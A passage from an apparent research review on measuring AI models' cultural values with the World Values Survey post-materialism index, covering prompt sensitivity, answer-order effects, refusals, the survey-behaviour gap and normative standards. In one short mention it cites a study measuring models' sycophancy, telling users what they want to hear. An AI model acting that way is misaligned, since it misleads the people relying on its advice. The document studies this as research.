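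The equal weights also affect what the distances measure. Trust counts as much as post-materialism, although it correlates much less strongly with the dimension in Inglehart and Welzel's analysis. On the vertical axis, one question about children's qualities supplies four of the eight components. Daryani and colleagues scored people and models the same way, so the comparison is fair, but other weights could give different distances.

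The only separate result for the post-materialism index is an average over all the models' estimates, which was 1.80, compared with 1.78 among survey respondents (balance scores of −20 and −22). The models' estimates of human publics therefore do not seem to lean towards post-materialism overall, although they overstated tolerance of homosexuality much more, at 4.3 on a ten-point scale compared with 3.6. But the two index averages may not cover the same mix of countries, and errors in opposite directions could cancel out. An average over all years also can't show whether the estimates rose or fell when the survey results did.

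Daryani and colleagues have published the models' answers, so a direct test would not require new prompts. Researchers could calculate the index for Germany in 2006, 2013 and 2018 from each model's estimates and compare it with the survey results. These answers would not show whether a model attributes the change to generational replacement, because the prompts covered all adults together, not separate birth cohorts.

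## Are a model's scores stable enough to interpret?

The scores are stable enough to support broad claims, such as that most models lean towards self-expression, but usually not precise ones, such as that a particular model is closest to Finland. A model may answer the same survey question differently if researchers change the tone of the instruction, reverse the order of the answer options or ask again.

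### Twelve models and thirty wordings

Nguyen and Ahmad put the cultural map's ten questions to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and nine small models that anyone can download. They kept the questions fixed but wrote thirty versions of the instruction before them. Ten were neutral ("You are a typical person responding to the following survey question"), ten were friendly, and ten were combative, telling the model to be blunt. They also ran one neutral version ten times to see how much the answers varied by chance.

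For each model and question, they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

(spread across repeats + spread across wordings) ÷ spread between models

The ratio is the standard deviation of a model's own answers divided by the standard deviation of the models' average answers. If it is above 1, a model's answers vary more than the models differ from one another, so a single answer can't reliably distinguish that model from the average model.

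On the post-materialism item, Mistral-7B's answers had a spread of 0.68 across repeats and 0.46 across wordings, while the spread between models was 0.67. The first two spreads add up to 1.14, which is 1.7 times the spread between models.

Nguyen and Ahmad could calculate the ratio for 117 of the 120 pairs of model and question. In 49 of those pairs it was above 1, and in 14 it was above 2. The ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o, two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini and none for Qwen2.5-3B, so larger models do not necessarily give more stable scores.

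Changing only the prompt's tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 map units, more than half the distance between Finland and Jordan, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by 0.1. Both the friendly and the combative wordings pushed models, on average, towards self-expression and secular values. Two studies that use different tones could therefore produce different scores for an unchanged model.

### The post-materialism item

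The post-materialism item was the second least reliable of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.18. Only the abortion question was less reliable, at 1.38. But no model was close to 1.18 on the post-materialism item. Six had ratios of 0.87 or less, and the other six were at 1.48 or more.

| Model | Spread across repeats | Spread across wordings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
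| Gemma2-2B | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00 | 1.04 | 1.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 1.14 | 2.34 |
| Yi-6B | 0.88 | 0.83 | 2.58 |

(Claude's zero for repeats reflects the settings used, which allowed almost no random variation, so its ratio is probably too low.)

On the usual index, thirty answers can have a standard deviation of at most about 1.02, which occurs when half score 1 and half score 3. The standard deviations across wordings for GPT-4o and Claude are larger, so Nguyen and Ahmad must have scored the item differently.

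The analysis may have used the number, from 1 to 4, of the goal that the model put first. If so, switching from giving people more say (number 2) to protecting free speech (number 4) would count as a large change, although both goals are post-materialist. The result is good evidence that several models change their answers to this item, but it doesn't show how much their scores on the post-materialism index change.

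### What the ratio can and cannot show

The "signal" in the ratio is only how much the models differ from each other, so the ratio rises when they differ less. If the spread between models on the post-materialism item had been 0.30 instead of 0.67, Mistral's ratio would have been 3.8, even with the same answers.

A model can also have a low ratio even when its answers change often with the wording. When asked about homosexuality, Claude departed from its original answer for 25 of the other 29 wordings, but its ratio was only 0.57 because the models' answers differed widely from one another. A researcher who wants to know which public a model resembles should compare the noise with the differences between publics, not between models.

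The ratio also adds the two kinds of noise, which overstates their combined effect if they are independent. The usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. On Nguyen and Ahmad's published figures, that would leave about a third of the pairs above 1, instead of 42 per cent. The ratio describes single answers, whereas a position on the map averages the answers to ten wordings, which cancels some of the noise. Averaging doesn't cancel the effect of a tone that all ten wordings share, so the shift of 2.4 units is more worrying than the count of 49 pairs.

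None of the twelve models is among today's strongest, and nine have at most 8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The results for GPT-4o and Claude suggest that larger models have the problem too, but newer models may give more stable scores.

### Positions beyond every country

With neutral wording, GPT-4o-mini's average position on the horizontal axis was 6.05. Reversing the map's formula gives a component score of (6.05 − 0.38) ÷ 1.81, or 3.1. Nguyen and Ahmad do not list the coordinates of their 88 countries, but if the countries' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, only about one country in 1,000 would be that far out. GPT-4o-mini is therefore very probably beyond all of them. Two of the Qwen models were at 3.8 and 4.0 on the vertical axis, far above the published chart's upper limit of 2.6.

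Models can reach such positions because they can give the most extreme answer every time, as GPT-4o-mini did when asked about homosexuality. A country's average would be that extreme only if every respondent gave that answer.

Every model has a nearest country, even when the two are far apart. If a model falls outside the human range, its nearest country is just one of the outermost on that side, and naming it suggests a resemblance that may not exist.

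Even well inside the range, the nearest country can depend on small differences. In Tao and colleagues' study, Finland was only 0.01 units closer to GPT-4o than Andorra was. Nguyen and Ahmad placed GPT-4o about 0.45 units from the reference position they took from that study, perhaps partly because they built their map from fewer countries. A shift of that size can easily change which country is nearest, but it would not move GPT-4o out of the self-expression half of the map.

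### Refusals are not random gaps

Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion under all thirty wordings, and AceGPT refused to answer the question about national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad required an answer to every question, so neither model has a position on the map.

Refusals can bias a model's scores because they are not spread randomly across questions. Developers train models to be careful about contested subjects, and several of the questions that best separate countries on the map are contested, so the missing answers are concentrated on those questions. Losing a random tenth of a survey's forms, by contrast, would make its results less precise but not biased.

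Counting a refusal as an answer that never varies would make a model look perfectly reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad avoided this for complete refusals, but partial refusals can have a similar effect. For example, AceGPT gave a usable answer about the importance of God under only four of the thirty wordings. Those four answers were identical, so its spread across wordings was zero.

Filling in missing answers is no safer, because the score then depends on the answers the researchers choose. For example, Nguyen and Ahmad assigned AceGPT a middling answer on national pride, which put it nearest to countries in East Asia and eastern Europe. If they had chosen "very proud", it would have scored closer to the traditional end.

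Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also distort the results. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT had refused the original question. The median ratio was 1.45 with that wording and fell to 0.95 when they returned to the survey's wording.

A few missing answers need not matter much. In the scenario test by Didenko and colleagues, about 2 per cent of replies were unusable. Replacing them with the model's most common answer to the same scenario hardly affected how well the rankings of models agreed.

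### The order of the answers

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five leading models on 180 opinion questions. They reversed the answer scales, so that "very important" came last instead of first, and compared replies given as numbers with replies given in words. Neither change affects what a question means, but on a scale from 0 to 1 the answers often moved by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the publics of different countries.

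Khan and colleagues also tested an earlier finding that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o did favour some nationalities when it had to choose between lives in two countries, but when they added a "no preference" option, it chose that every time. The four-item battery has no such option, because Inglehart wanted to force a choice. A model may therefore rank the four goals only because the format requires a ranking.

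Newer studies suggest that the order of the answer options matters more than the wording of the question. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) measured how often four families of models kept to their most common answer when the prompt changed. On opinion questions, including some from the World Values Survey, the average was 89 per cent when the instruction was paraphrased but only 33 per cent when the options were reordered.

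The 33 per cent figure may be too low. Kamal and colleagues say they tracked the correct answer through each reordering for questions that had one, but opinion questions have no correct answer. If they compared only the letters for those questions, a model that chose the same opinion every time, as that option moved from A to B, C and D, would have scored just 25 per cent.

Other evidence still points to a real effect. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the answer scale moved a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale, even after the answers were converted back to the original order. The model favoured options near the end of the list. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Rupprecht and colleagues found the same preference in almost all of the 18 models it tested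 on World Values Survey questions.

Different models favour different answer positions. *SCOPE* (2025) found that, on four-option questions, several models picked the first option most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards the third. No single correction for position would therefore work for every model.

Paraphrasing is less of a problem, at least for larger models. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found that large models were at least as consistent as their human participants. But the models were less consistent on controversial subjects such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones, and several of the map's questions are controversial.

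The way researchers collect the answers can matter as much as the prompt. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, asked a Mistral model to reason before answering and compared its answers with those of Americans. The model looked fairly close to Americans when he sampled many replies, with a mean squared difference of 0.022, compared with 0.009 between Americans and Britons. When the model always picked the most likely next word, the difference was 0.188, larger than the 0.069 between Germans and Iranians.

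### How a habit can look like a value

The four goals usually appear in the sequence Daryani and colleagues list: maintaining order, giving people more say, fighting rising prices, and protecting free speech. Materialist and post-materialist goals therefore alternate, so a model that always picks the first two options, or always the last two, regardless of their content, chooses one of each kind and scores 2, or "mixed".

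Reversing or rotating the list doesn't expose a model's habit of choosing the first two goals. Reversing it puts free speech and prices first, which is another mixed pair. Rotating it moves the first goal to the end each time, so the two types still alternate and the model scores 2 in every rotation. Its index score would be stable across all these orders even though the content of the goals had no influence on its answers.

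Rotation works better when researchers count only single choices. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), seventeen models chose among ten answers to each dilemma, one for each of ten cultural groups. The models modestly favored the first position, but every group's answer appeared there about equally often, so no group gained from it. The post-materialism index depends on pairs of goals, so testing it properly requires shuffling the list. The four goals can appear in 24 orders. In a third of these, the first two goals are of the same type, so a model that chooses by position would sometimes score 1 or 3.

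Response habits can make a model's scores on personality tests misleading. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a questionnaire with statements such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person tends to agree with the first and disagree with the second, but a model that favours high numbers on the answer scale agrees with both. Such habits accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent between people.

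The share may differ for value surveys, but the finding weakens any argument that treats differences between models as differences in values. Such habits could also partly explain why the noise-to-signal ratio varies between models.

The same problem affects the rankings by Didenko and colleagues. The rankings agreed better than chance across roles, topics and languages, although the average share of emancipative or secular choices ranged from 57 to 80 per cent depending on the model's role. But the emancipative or secular option was usually listed second, so a habit of picking the second option would also help keep the rankings stable.

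### A score that chance could produce

A model that chooses at random averages 2.0 on the post-materialism index, so it could look like a typical Western European of 2006, when the region's balance score was only slightly above zero.

If a model chooses at random, its individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.58. Over ten independent replies, chance can easily produce an average between about 1.6 and 2.4. With 100 replies, the range narrows to between 1.9 and 2.1, so an average of 2.3 would be good evidence that the choices were not random, though the model could still be favoring certain positions in the list.

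The individual goals a model chooses are more informative than its average score. If a model answers at random, each goal will be among its two choices about half the time. If it chooses by position in the list, its choices will change when the list is shuffled. Only a model that responds to the content will keep choosing the same goals wherever they appear.

### What a published score should include

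Of fourteen earlier tests of models' values reviewed by Didenko and colleagues, only three came with any statistic on reliability. A score on the post-materialism index should come with at least the following:

- the exact prompt, the model version, the date and the sampling settings
- the share of replies that include each of the four goals, as well as the index
- results from all 24 orders of the goals, or a random selection of them
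- the range of scores across several wordings and at least two tones
- dozens of replies per condition, as Libovický recommends, where the settings allow replies to vary
- the number of refusals and how they were handled
- for any "nearest country", its distance and how often it stays the nearest when the wording changes

Testing all 24 orders of the options with five wordings and ten repeats takes only 1,200 short prompts, and software such as *QSTN* (2025) can shuffle the options automatically. Khan and colleagues also recommend that researchers register their methods in advance, because researchers who try several formats could otherwise report only the one with the most striking result.

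The largest effect refusals could have on a score is easy to calculate. Suppose 5 per cent of replies are refusals and the rest average 2.6 on a scale from 1 (materialist) to 3 (post-materialist). If every refusal had been a materialist answer, the average would be 0.95 × 2.6 + 0.05 × 1, or 2.52. If every one had been post-materialist, it would be 2.62. With 40 per cent refusals, the range would be 1.96 to 2.76, which includes the midpoint of 2, so we could no longer tell from the score which way the model leans.

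## Do survey answers show which values a model expresses in use?

Survey answers are a weak guide to the values a model expresses in use. Models lean towards self-expression in both questionnaires and ordinary replies, but a model's answer to a particular question often fails to predict its choice in a concrete situation. Post-materialism has hardly been tested fairly. In the one study that turned the survey item into everyday dilemmas, people's answers to the item didn't predict their choices in the dilemmas either.

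### What could the index mean for a model?

In Inglehart's theory, a person's score reflects how secure their youth was. A language model had no youth, though much of its training text comes from people who experienced scarcity or security when young. Training mixes text from all of them, so the model's score can't reflect any one upbringing.

"Post-materialist" can still describe a model in a more modest sense. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) defines a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a model's reply to a subjective question. Huang and colleagues judge this from the reply and make no claim about the model's internals. On that definition, a post-materialist model is one whose replies regularly put participation and free speech ahead of order and stable prices when it can't recommend all of them. A model can fit this description without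 having had a childhood, but its replies must show the same priorities outside the questionnaire.

In people, three findings support the index, and researchers can look for only two of them in a model:

| Finding in people | Can researchers test it on a model? |
|---|---|
| Cohorts that grew up more secure score higher and keep their lead as they age | No |
| Scores go with other attitudes, such as approval of demonstrations | Yes, across many models or many personas |
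| Scores go with behaviour, such as support for environmental movements | Yes, by giving the model tasks |

The cohort pattern has no real counterpart in AI models. Even stability over time would prove nothing, because a released model's parameters stay the same until its developer changes them. Researchers could imitate a period effect by stating in the prompt that prices are rising by 10 per cent a year and checking whether the model picks "fighting rising prices" more often. But such a shift would not show that the model felt less secure, because a sensible adviser who felt no less secure would also pick that answer more often.

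Researchers can test whether a model's value score correlates with its other attitudes, but the results are hard to interpret. One model has only one default score, so calculating a correlation requires either many models or one model answering as many different people. Differences between models may come from response habits, and personas may only reproduce correlations that the model learned from text about people. Most studies haven't looked at these correlations. Libovický knows of no earlier survey test of models that accounted for correlations between questions, and proposes a measure that does, the self-correlation distance.

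That leaves behaviour, which is also what matters most to users.

### Turning the survey into dilemmas

In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) rewrote the cultural map's ten questions as 600 dilemmas set in families, workplaces and the law. For example, a question about how important religion is might become a dilemma about whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. A Google model drafted the dilemmas, and the researchers chose which to keep. They tested three small open models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, on half of the dilemmas and directly read the probabilities each model gave to the two options.

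As a check that the dilemmas measured the same things as the survey, 65 Vietnamese respondents each answered the ten survey questions and 30 dilemmas, three for each question. For six of the ten questions, at least one of two statistical tests showed a relationship between the survey answer and the dilemma choices. The correlation was strongest for the importance of God, at 0.65.

The post-materialism item was not among the six, and its correlation with the matching dilemmas was −0.11. With 65 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.35 to +0.15, so a weak link is possible but a strong one is unlikely. Dang and colleagues explain that their dilemmas are about personal choices, whereas the item is about priorities for a country. Someone may, for example, take a dull, secure job and still want the government to put free speech first.

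Six out of ten is also a generous count, because it includes trust, whose correlation was negative (−0.30). At face value, more trusting people tended to choose the more wary option.

When the three models answered the survey questions directly, they clustered in the secular, self-expressive corner of the map, and their responses to the dilemmas placed them further into it. Dang and colleagues conclude that direct questions hide models' preferences. The direct answers provide some support for this. Llama refused 30 per cent of the questions when the prompt included a detailed national profile, and 40 per cent of Qwen's answers were a noncommittal 5 or 6 out of 10.

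However, the scoring may explain part of the shift. Dang and colleagues convert the probability that a model picks an option into a position on the survey's scale, so a probability of 0.9 becomes 1 + 0.9 × 9, or 9.1, on a ten-point scale. But a model may pick an option with high probability even if it would rate that option only slightly above the other, and token probabilities are often too concentrated on one answer. The dilemmas could therefore make a mild preference look strong.

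### Why moving a model on one dimension moves it on the other

Dang and colleagues also tried to change the models' values without retraining them, using a method called activation steering. They recorded a model's internal activity as it processed a dilemma followed by the self-expression option, and again with the survival option. They averaged the difference between the two over many dilemmas to get a direction in the model's internal activity. Adding a multiple of this direction while the model answers new dilemmas should push its choices towards self-expression, and subtracting it should push them towards survival.

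Steering the three models along one dimension of the map also moved them between 0.72 and 0.81 units on the other for every unit of intended movement, when ideally the other dimension would not change. Steering towards self-expression and steering towards secular values moved the models along almost the same path.

The likely reason is that the two dimensions vary together across human societies. In the survey data that Dang and colleagues used, countries' scores on them correlate at 0.47. A model trained on human text may have learned something like a single contrast between liberal and conservative choices, so that steering along either dimension moves it along that contrast. The ratio slightly exaggerates the overlap because it ignores the direction of the sideways movement and so includes random drift. But random drift would not produce two nearly identical paths.

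The post-materialism item could contribute little to differences between countries in this study. For the detailed national profiles, Dang and colleagues rounded each country's average answer to the nearest option. Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam all rounded to "mixed" on this item, so a model received the same sentence about national goals whether it was answering as a Dane or as an Indian.

### Stated values and chosen actions

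Psychologists use the term "value-action gap" for the difference between what people claim to value and what they do. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested seven models for this gap, using 56 values from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria or work in India. Each model rated its agreement with a value and, in a separate task, chose between two written actions, one in line with the value and one against it. One model disagreed with "social power" at work in India but chose the action of making decisions for the team and enforcing its own deadlines.

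The two responses conflicted in 14 to 19 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The study's main measure makes the gap look much larger, with "alignment rates" between 0.18 and 0.56. This rate is an F1 score, which here leaves out every case where the model endorsed a value and chose the matching action. Most cases were of this kind. GPT-3.5-turbo's responses matched 81 per cent of the time, but its alignment rate was 0.18.

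A match of 81 per cent is also less impressive than it sounds, because many matches could occur by chance. If a model endorsed three-quarters of the values and independently chose three-quarters of the corresponding actions, its answers and actions would match 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

The direction of the conflicts suggests that some of them come from response habits. In 1,385 of GPT-3.5-turbo's 1,421 conflicts, it rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it. Claude Sonnet 4 did the reverse in 903 of its 1,106 conflicts. A model that tends to agree more in one format than in the other would produce this one-sided pattern whatever the values were.

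In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with 206 questions from the World Values Survey, including some on post-materialism. They compared models' answers with the same models' ratings of actions in everyday situations, and most of the correlations were between 0.1 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, the answers account for only 9 per cent of the variation in the ratings. They report no separate figure for post-materialism. The situations, like Dang's dilemmas, concern individuals' daily lives, so they may be an equally poor match for national priorities.

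In both of these studies, the "action" is still a response to a questionnaire. Studies that looked at how models behave in conversations or more realistic scenarios found even weaker links, although they mostly measured personality and style of conversation:

- *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.09 between models' descriptions of themselves and human ratings of their behaviour. The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78.
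- *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) reports an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between questionnaire scores and behaviour in scenarios. The behaviour itself was consistent, with a correlation of 0.93 between random halves of the scenarios.
- *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that, for several traits, the statements a model agreed with more strongly were the ones it acted on less.

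Some evidence suggests that survey answers do reflect the values a model expresses in use. Moore and colleagues found that large models' multiple-choice answers were reasonably consistent with the positions they took in open-ended replies to the same question. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that a detailed questionnaire predicted a model's behaviour in the same session about as well as people's intentions predict their behaviour. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate sessions, the questionnaire no longer predicted sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but it still predicted how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

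These results are compatible if survey answers match a model's values in use more closely when the survey and the task are similar. In that case, a model's choice among the four goals should predict the priorities in its essay on national policy fairly well, but hardly predict its advice about a family budget.

Even when a model correctly predicts its own behaviour, its self-report may largely describe how AI systems usually behave. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how they would behave and found that other models' descriptions of themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own description did (0.35 against 0.24). Answers to questions about "capable AI agents in general" predicted behaviour just as well as answers to questions about the model itself.

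### Values in ordinary replies

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* provides the best evidence that the lean towards self-expression is more than a product of questionnaires. The researchers gave 21 models everyday requests, such as travel recommendations or help with writing, and scored the replies on both dimensions of the map. In English, almost all the models' average scores were on the secular and self-expression side, but in Hindi some models' scores shifted towards tradition and survival.

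The study also asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among prepared replies to the same requests. Their preferences were spread over the whole map, and only 41 per cent fell in the region that the models' English replies covered. The comparison is imperfect because the people chose among prepared replies, while the models wrote their own.

Comparing models' advice with people's survey answers is risky because the tasks differ. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* scored three models' advice on ten personal dilemmas and compared it with national averages from the World Values Survey. On a five-point scale, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the averages. But survey respondents answered general questions, for example about gender roles, while the models advised individuals, such as a woman whose career was at stake. A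 person with traditional views may still tell a friend to keep her job. Without human advice on the same dilemmas, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the difference in task.

The values a model expresses also depend on the topic. The same models were more individualist than the survey averages on marriage but more deferential on whether to challenge a manager, a difference that a single score would hide.

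The largest studies of the values models express in real use come from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Huang and colleagues took a week of conversations from February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for a subjective reply. A Claude model identified 3,307 different values in them. The most common were helpfulness (23 per cent of conversations), professionalism (23 per cent) and transparency (17 per cent), all qualities of a good assistant. Public order and stable prices are not among the ten most common, perhaps only because few users ask a chatbot what their country's priorities should be.

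The labels also changed with the task and the user. "Healthy boundaries" was typical of relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" was typical of questions about controversial events. When a user expressed a value and Claude's reply supported it, Claude expressed the same value in about a fifth of cases. A survey prompt can't reveal this mirroring because it has no user with views of their own. Huang and colleagues doubt that scores from scales designed for people meaningfully describe a model.

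A follow-up, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, sorted the values into 339 groups and looked for those that tend to occur together in 309,815 newer conversations. It found four main contrasts: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution. None resembles the contrast between materialist and post-materialist goals.

Models may still have such a leaning. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the four contrasts capture only about 15 per cent of the variation left after Anthropic allowed for the task, topic and user's values. A leaning that appears only in rare conversations about public policy would barely show up in these contrasts. The labels also came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models studied.

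A survey answer is a single reply at the start of a conversation, so it cannot show how the values a model expresses change as the conversation goes on. *Model vs. User* (2026) tested models in simulated conversations in which the user pressed for different values. The models initially favored universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and self-direction. Researchers could steer them away from these values, but the effect often faded or reversed later in the conversation.

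### A design for scoring free text

None of these studies measures post-materialism in what models write about public policy. The following design would, but nobody has run it, and all its results are invented for illustration.

Researchers would start with several hundred requests for policy advice that leave the priorities open. For example, a new minister might ask for a speech on what the government should do first, or a city council might ask for a plan to spend a surplus. The requests should concern countries or cities, because personal dilemmas seem to measure something else. They should not mention any of the goals in the twelve-item battery. They should also cover many areas of policy, since requests only about policing would make any writer look materialist. The model would answer each request in a new conversation.

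Coders would then read each reply without knowing who wrote it and list the three goals with the highest priority in it, choosing from the twelve goals plus "creating more jobs". They would need a rule for ordering the goals, such as going by any explicit ranking, then by the amount of money given to each goal, then by the amount of text about it.

For the standard score, researchers would ignore jobs and look at the first two remaining goals. A reply counts as materialist if both are materialist, as post-materialist if both are among the five goals that earn points on the longer index, and as mixed otherwise. For the second score, jobs counts as a materialist goal. A hundred replies might look like this:

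| First three goals in the reply | Replies | Standard score | Score with jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free speech, more say, jobs | 30 | Post-materialist | Post-materialist |
| Jobs, more say, free speech | 20 | Post-materialist | Mixed |
| Order, more say, prices | 20 | Mixed | Mixed |
| Jobs, prices, more say | 15 | Mixed | Materialist |
| Order, prices, jobs | 15 | Materialist | Materialist |

The standard balance score is 50 − 15, or +35. With jobs included, it is 30 − 30, or 0. Researchers can calculate both scores from the same replies, so they do not need a second version of the requests.

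The difference probably matters for models. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) had five models rate a proposed stimulus package from 0 to 100 while he varied the forecasts. High unemployment lowered the rating by 26 points on average, and high inflation lowered it by only 6. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, the figures were 42 and 2. The ratio depends on how large a rise in each he described. Still, a model with these priorities might well not choose "fighting rising prices" and so look post-materialist on the standard score.

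Neither score has a natural zero. If the first two goals were picked at random from the twelve, 22.7 per cent of replies would be materialist (6/12 × 5/11) and 15.2 per cent post-materialist (5/12 × 4/11), for a balance of about −8. Under these rules, counting jobs as materialist can only lower a score or leave it unchanged, so a fall is not informative by itself.

Having people answer the same requests would solve both problems. Suppose the model scores +35 and the national survey gives −20, a gap of 55 points. Part of that gap may come from the task, since a speech may invite talk of freedom and democracy in a way that a list of four goals does not. If people replying to the same requests scored +25, only 10 points of the gap would be due to the model. If their score also fell by about 35 points once jobs counted, the model's replies would emphasize jobs no more than people's do.

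Researchers can collect or find human texts of this kind. For example, *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026) compares the values in AI-written debates with those in matched human debates.

The human writers should also answer the ordinary survey battery. If their answers don't predict the priorities in their speeches, the same mismatch in a model would not be unusual.

Detecting a gap of 10 points would take a large study. If the model and a person each reply once to 200 requests, the margin of error on the difference is about 15 points. Reducing it to 10 points takes roughly 430 requests, or fewer if the two replies to a request tend to be similar. Asking the model for more replies to the same few requests would help much less than adding requests, because the choice of requests would still affect the score.

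Disagreement between coders would add more error. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, two language models judged the personal advice, and their judgments correlated at 0.575, which gives the average of the two a reliability of about 0.73 by the Spearman-Brown formula. Language models could do most of the coding here too, if they come from a different developer than the model under test and human coders check a sample.

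Researchers might eventually apply the same coding to real use. In February 2026, Anthropic began a pilot in which outside groups, including the AI evaluation organisation METR, write fixed questions that Claude answers about each conversation in a sample. One question could be "Which goals does this reply put first?" Real conversations would show what models recommend when people ask about policy, but researchers would have no human replies to the same requests for comparison.

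## Is a post-materialist leaning in a model a fault?

Whether a post-materialist leaning is a fault depends on the standard applied, because a position on the cultural map only describes a model's answers. Four standards can be seriously defended: a model should match the public it serves, uphold human rights everywhere, avoid taking sides, or let users choose. Suppose a model advises a country that puts fighting rising prices ahead of protecting free speech, and the model reverses those priorities without saying so. It would fail every standard except the human rights one, which would permit its advice but not require it.

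### From description to judgement

By Tao and colleagues' measure, the same GPT-4o answers showed almost no bias for Finland and a large bias for Jordan, so calling a model "biased" means little without naming the public it is compared with. *Measuring the Machine* argues that evaluations should reveal which values a model expresses and leave aside which values it ought to have. That is sensible advice for evaluators, but developers can't follow it, because any model they release will express some values.

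Suppose that 60 per cent of a country's adults choose order and prices, 35 per cent choose one goal of each type, and 5 per cent choose free speech and more say. These invented figures give a balance score of −55. A new minister asks a chatbot to draft a speech on what the government should do first, and doesn't mention any priorities of her own. The draft opens with press freedom and citizens' assemblies, and inflation appears only near the end. (Survey scores are a shaky guide to whether a particular model would write this.)

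### Matching the public

The democratic argument for a draft that starts with prices and order is that the minister answers to voters, who will live with the results of her policies. The scarcity hypothesis also supports such a draft. If people put prices first because they lack economic security, their ranking is a reasonable response to their circumstances. A model that learned its priorities mostly from people who already had that security may give advice that doesn't suit people without it.

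Matching also matters for safety, because developers pay people to rate content as harmful or harmless and use the ratings to train and test models. The choice of raters therefore affects what a model will refuse to write. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, found only eight safety datasets that recorded both raters' demographic details and their countries. They sorted the raters into the map's cultural zones, which are groups of countries such as Catholic Europe. In six of the eight datasets, a rater's zone helped predict the ratings even after controlling for age, gender and, where known, ethnicity.

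Adding the zone reduced the unexplained variation between raters only slightly, by 4.6 per cent on average and by 2.7 per cent without the dataset that showed the largest effect. In that dataset, raters from each culture judged a different set of images, so the images may explain part of the difference.

Small average differences can still matter for particular items. Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into four quarters and looked for items that a majority in exactly one quarter would probably call unsafe. About 10 per cent of items in most datasets qualified, or about 3 per cent under a stricter threshold. In the datasets with raters from the traditional, survival-oriented quarter, the majority was in that quarter for about two-thirds of these items. That quarter is opposite the secular, self-expressive one, where many models' default answers fall.

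The 10 per cent figure is rough, because an item could qualify if two of three raters in one quarter called it unsafe and none of three in another did. By the study's formula, such an item scores 0.64, above the main threshold of 0.5 but below a stricter one of 0.7. Most items had many more ratings, though not always from every quarter.

Two of the disputed items show what matching a group's ratings can involve. All five raters in the traditional, self-expressive quarter said an insult to the Catholic Church was harmful, while none of the eight in the secular, self-expressive quarter did. In the secular, self-expressive quarter, 11 of 15 raters said a message congratulating Uganda on fighting homosexuality was harmful, compared with 1 of 5 in the secular, survival-oriented quarter, so a developer who matched the survival-oriented raters would protect gay people less.

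### Upholding human rights

Rights exist partly to protect people from majorities. Discrimination harms its victims even when most people in a country approve of it, and a model that repeats the majority's view adds to the harm. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, also gives developers a standard from outside the AI industry.

Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tested whether models with less Western values are more likely to give answers that conflict with human rights. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The researchers put World Values Survey questions to five models and ranked countries by how closely the models' answers matched those of each country's public. They compared this ranking with others based on, for example, income or political rights, using a rank correlation,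 which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

Three language models checked each answer against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the models marked it as breaching an article.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3 | BLOOM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with being Western | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
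| Rank correlation with political rights | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Violations: Universal Declaration | 13.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 15.6% | 14.0% |
| Violations: Southeast Asian declaration | 16.7% | 13.5% | 15.8% | 14.2% | 13.7% |
| Violations: Arab charter | 13.0% | 10.8% | 16.4% | 12.3% | 15.4% |
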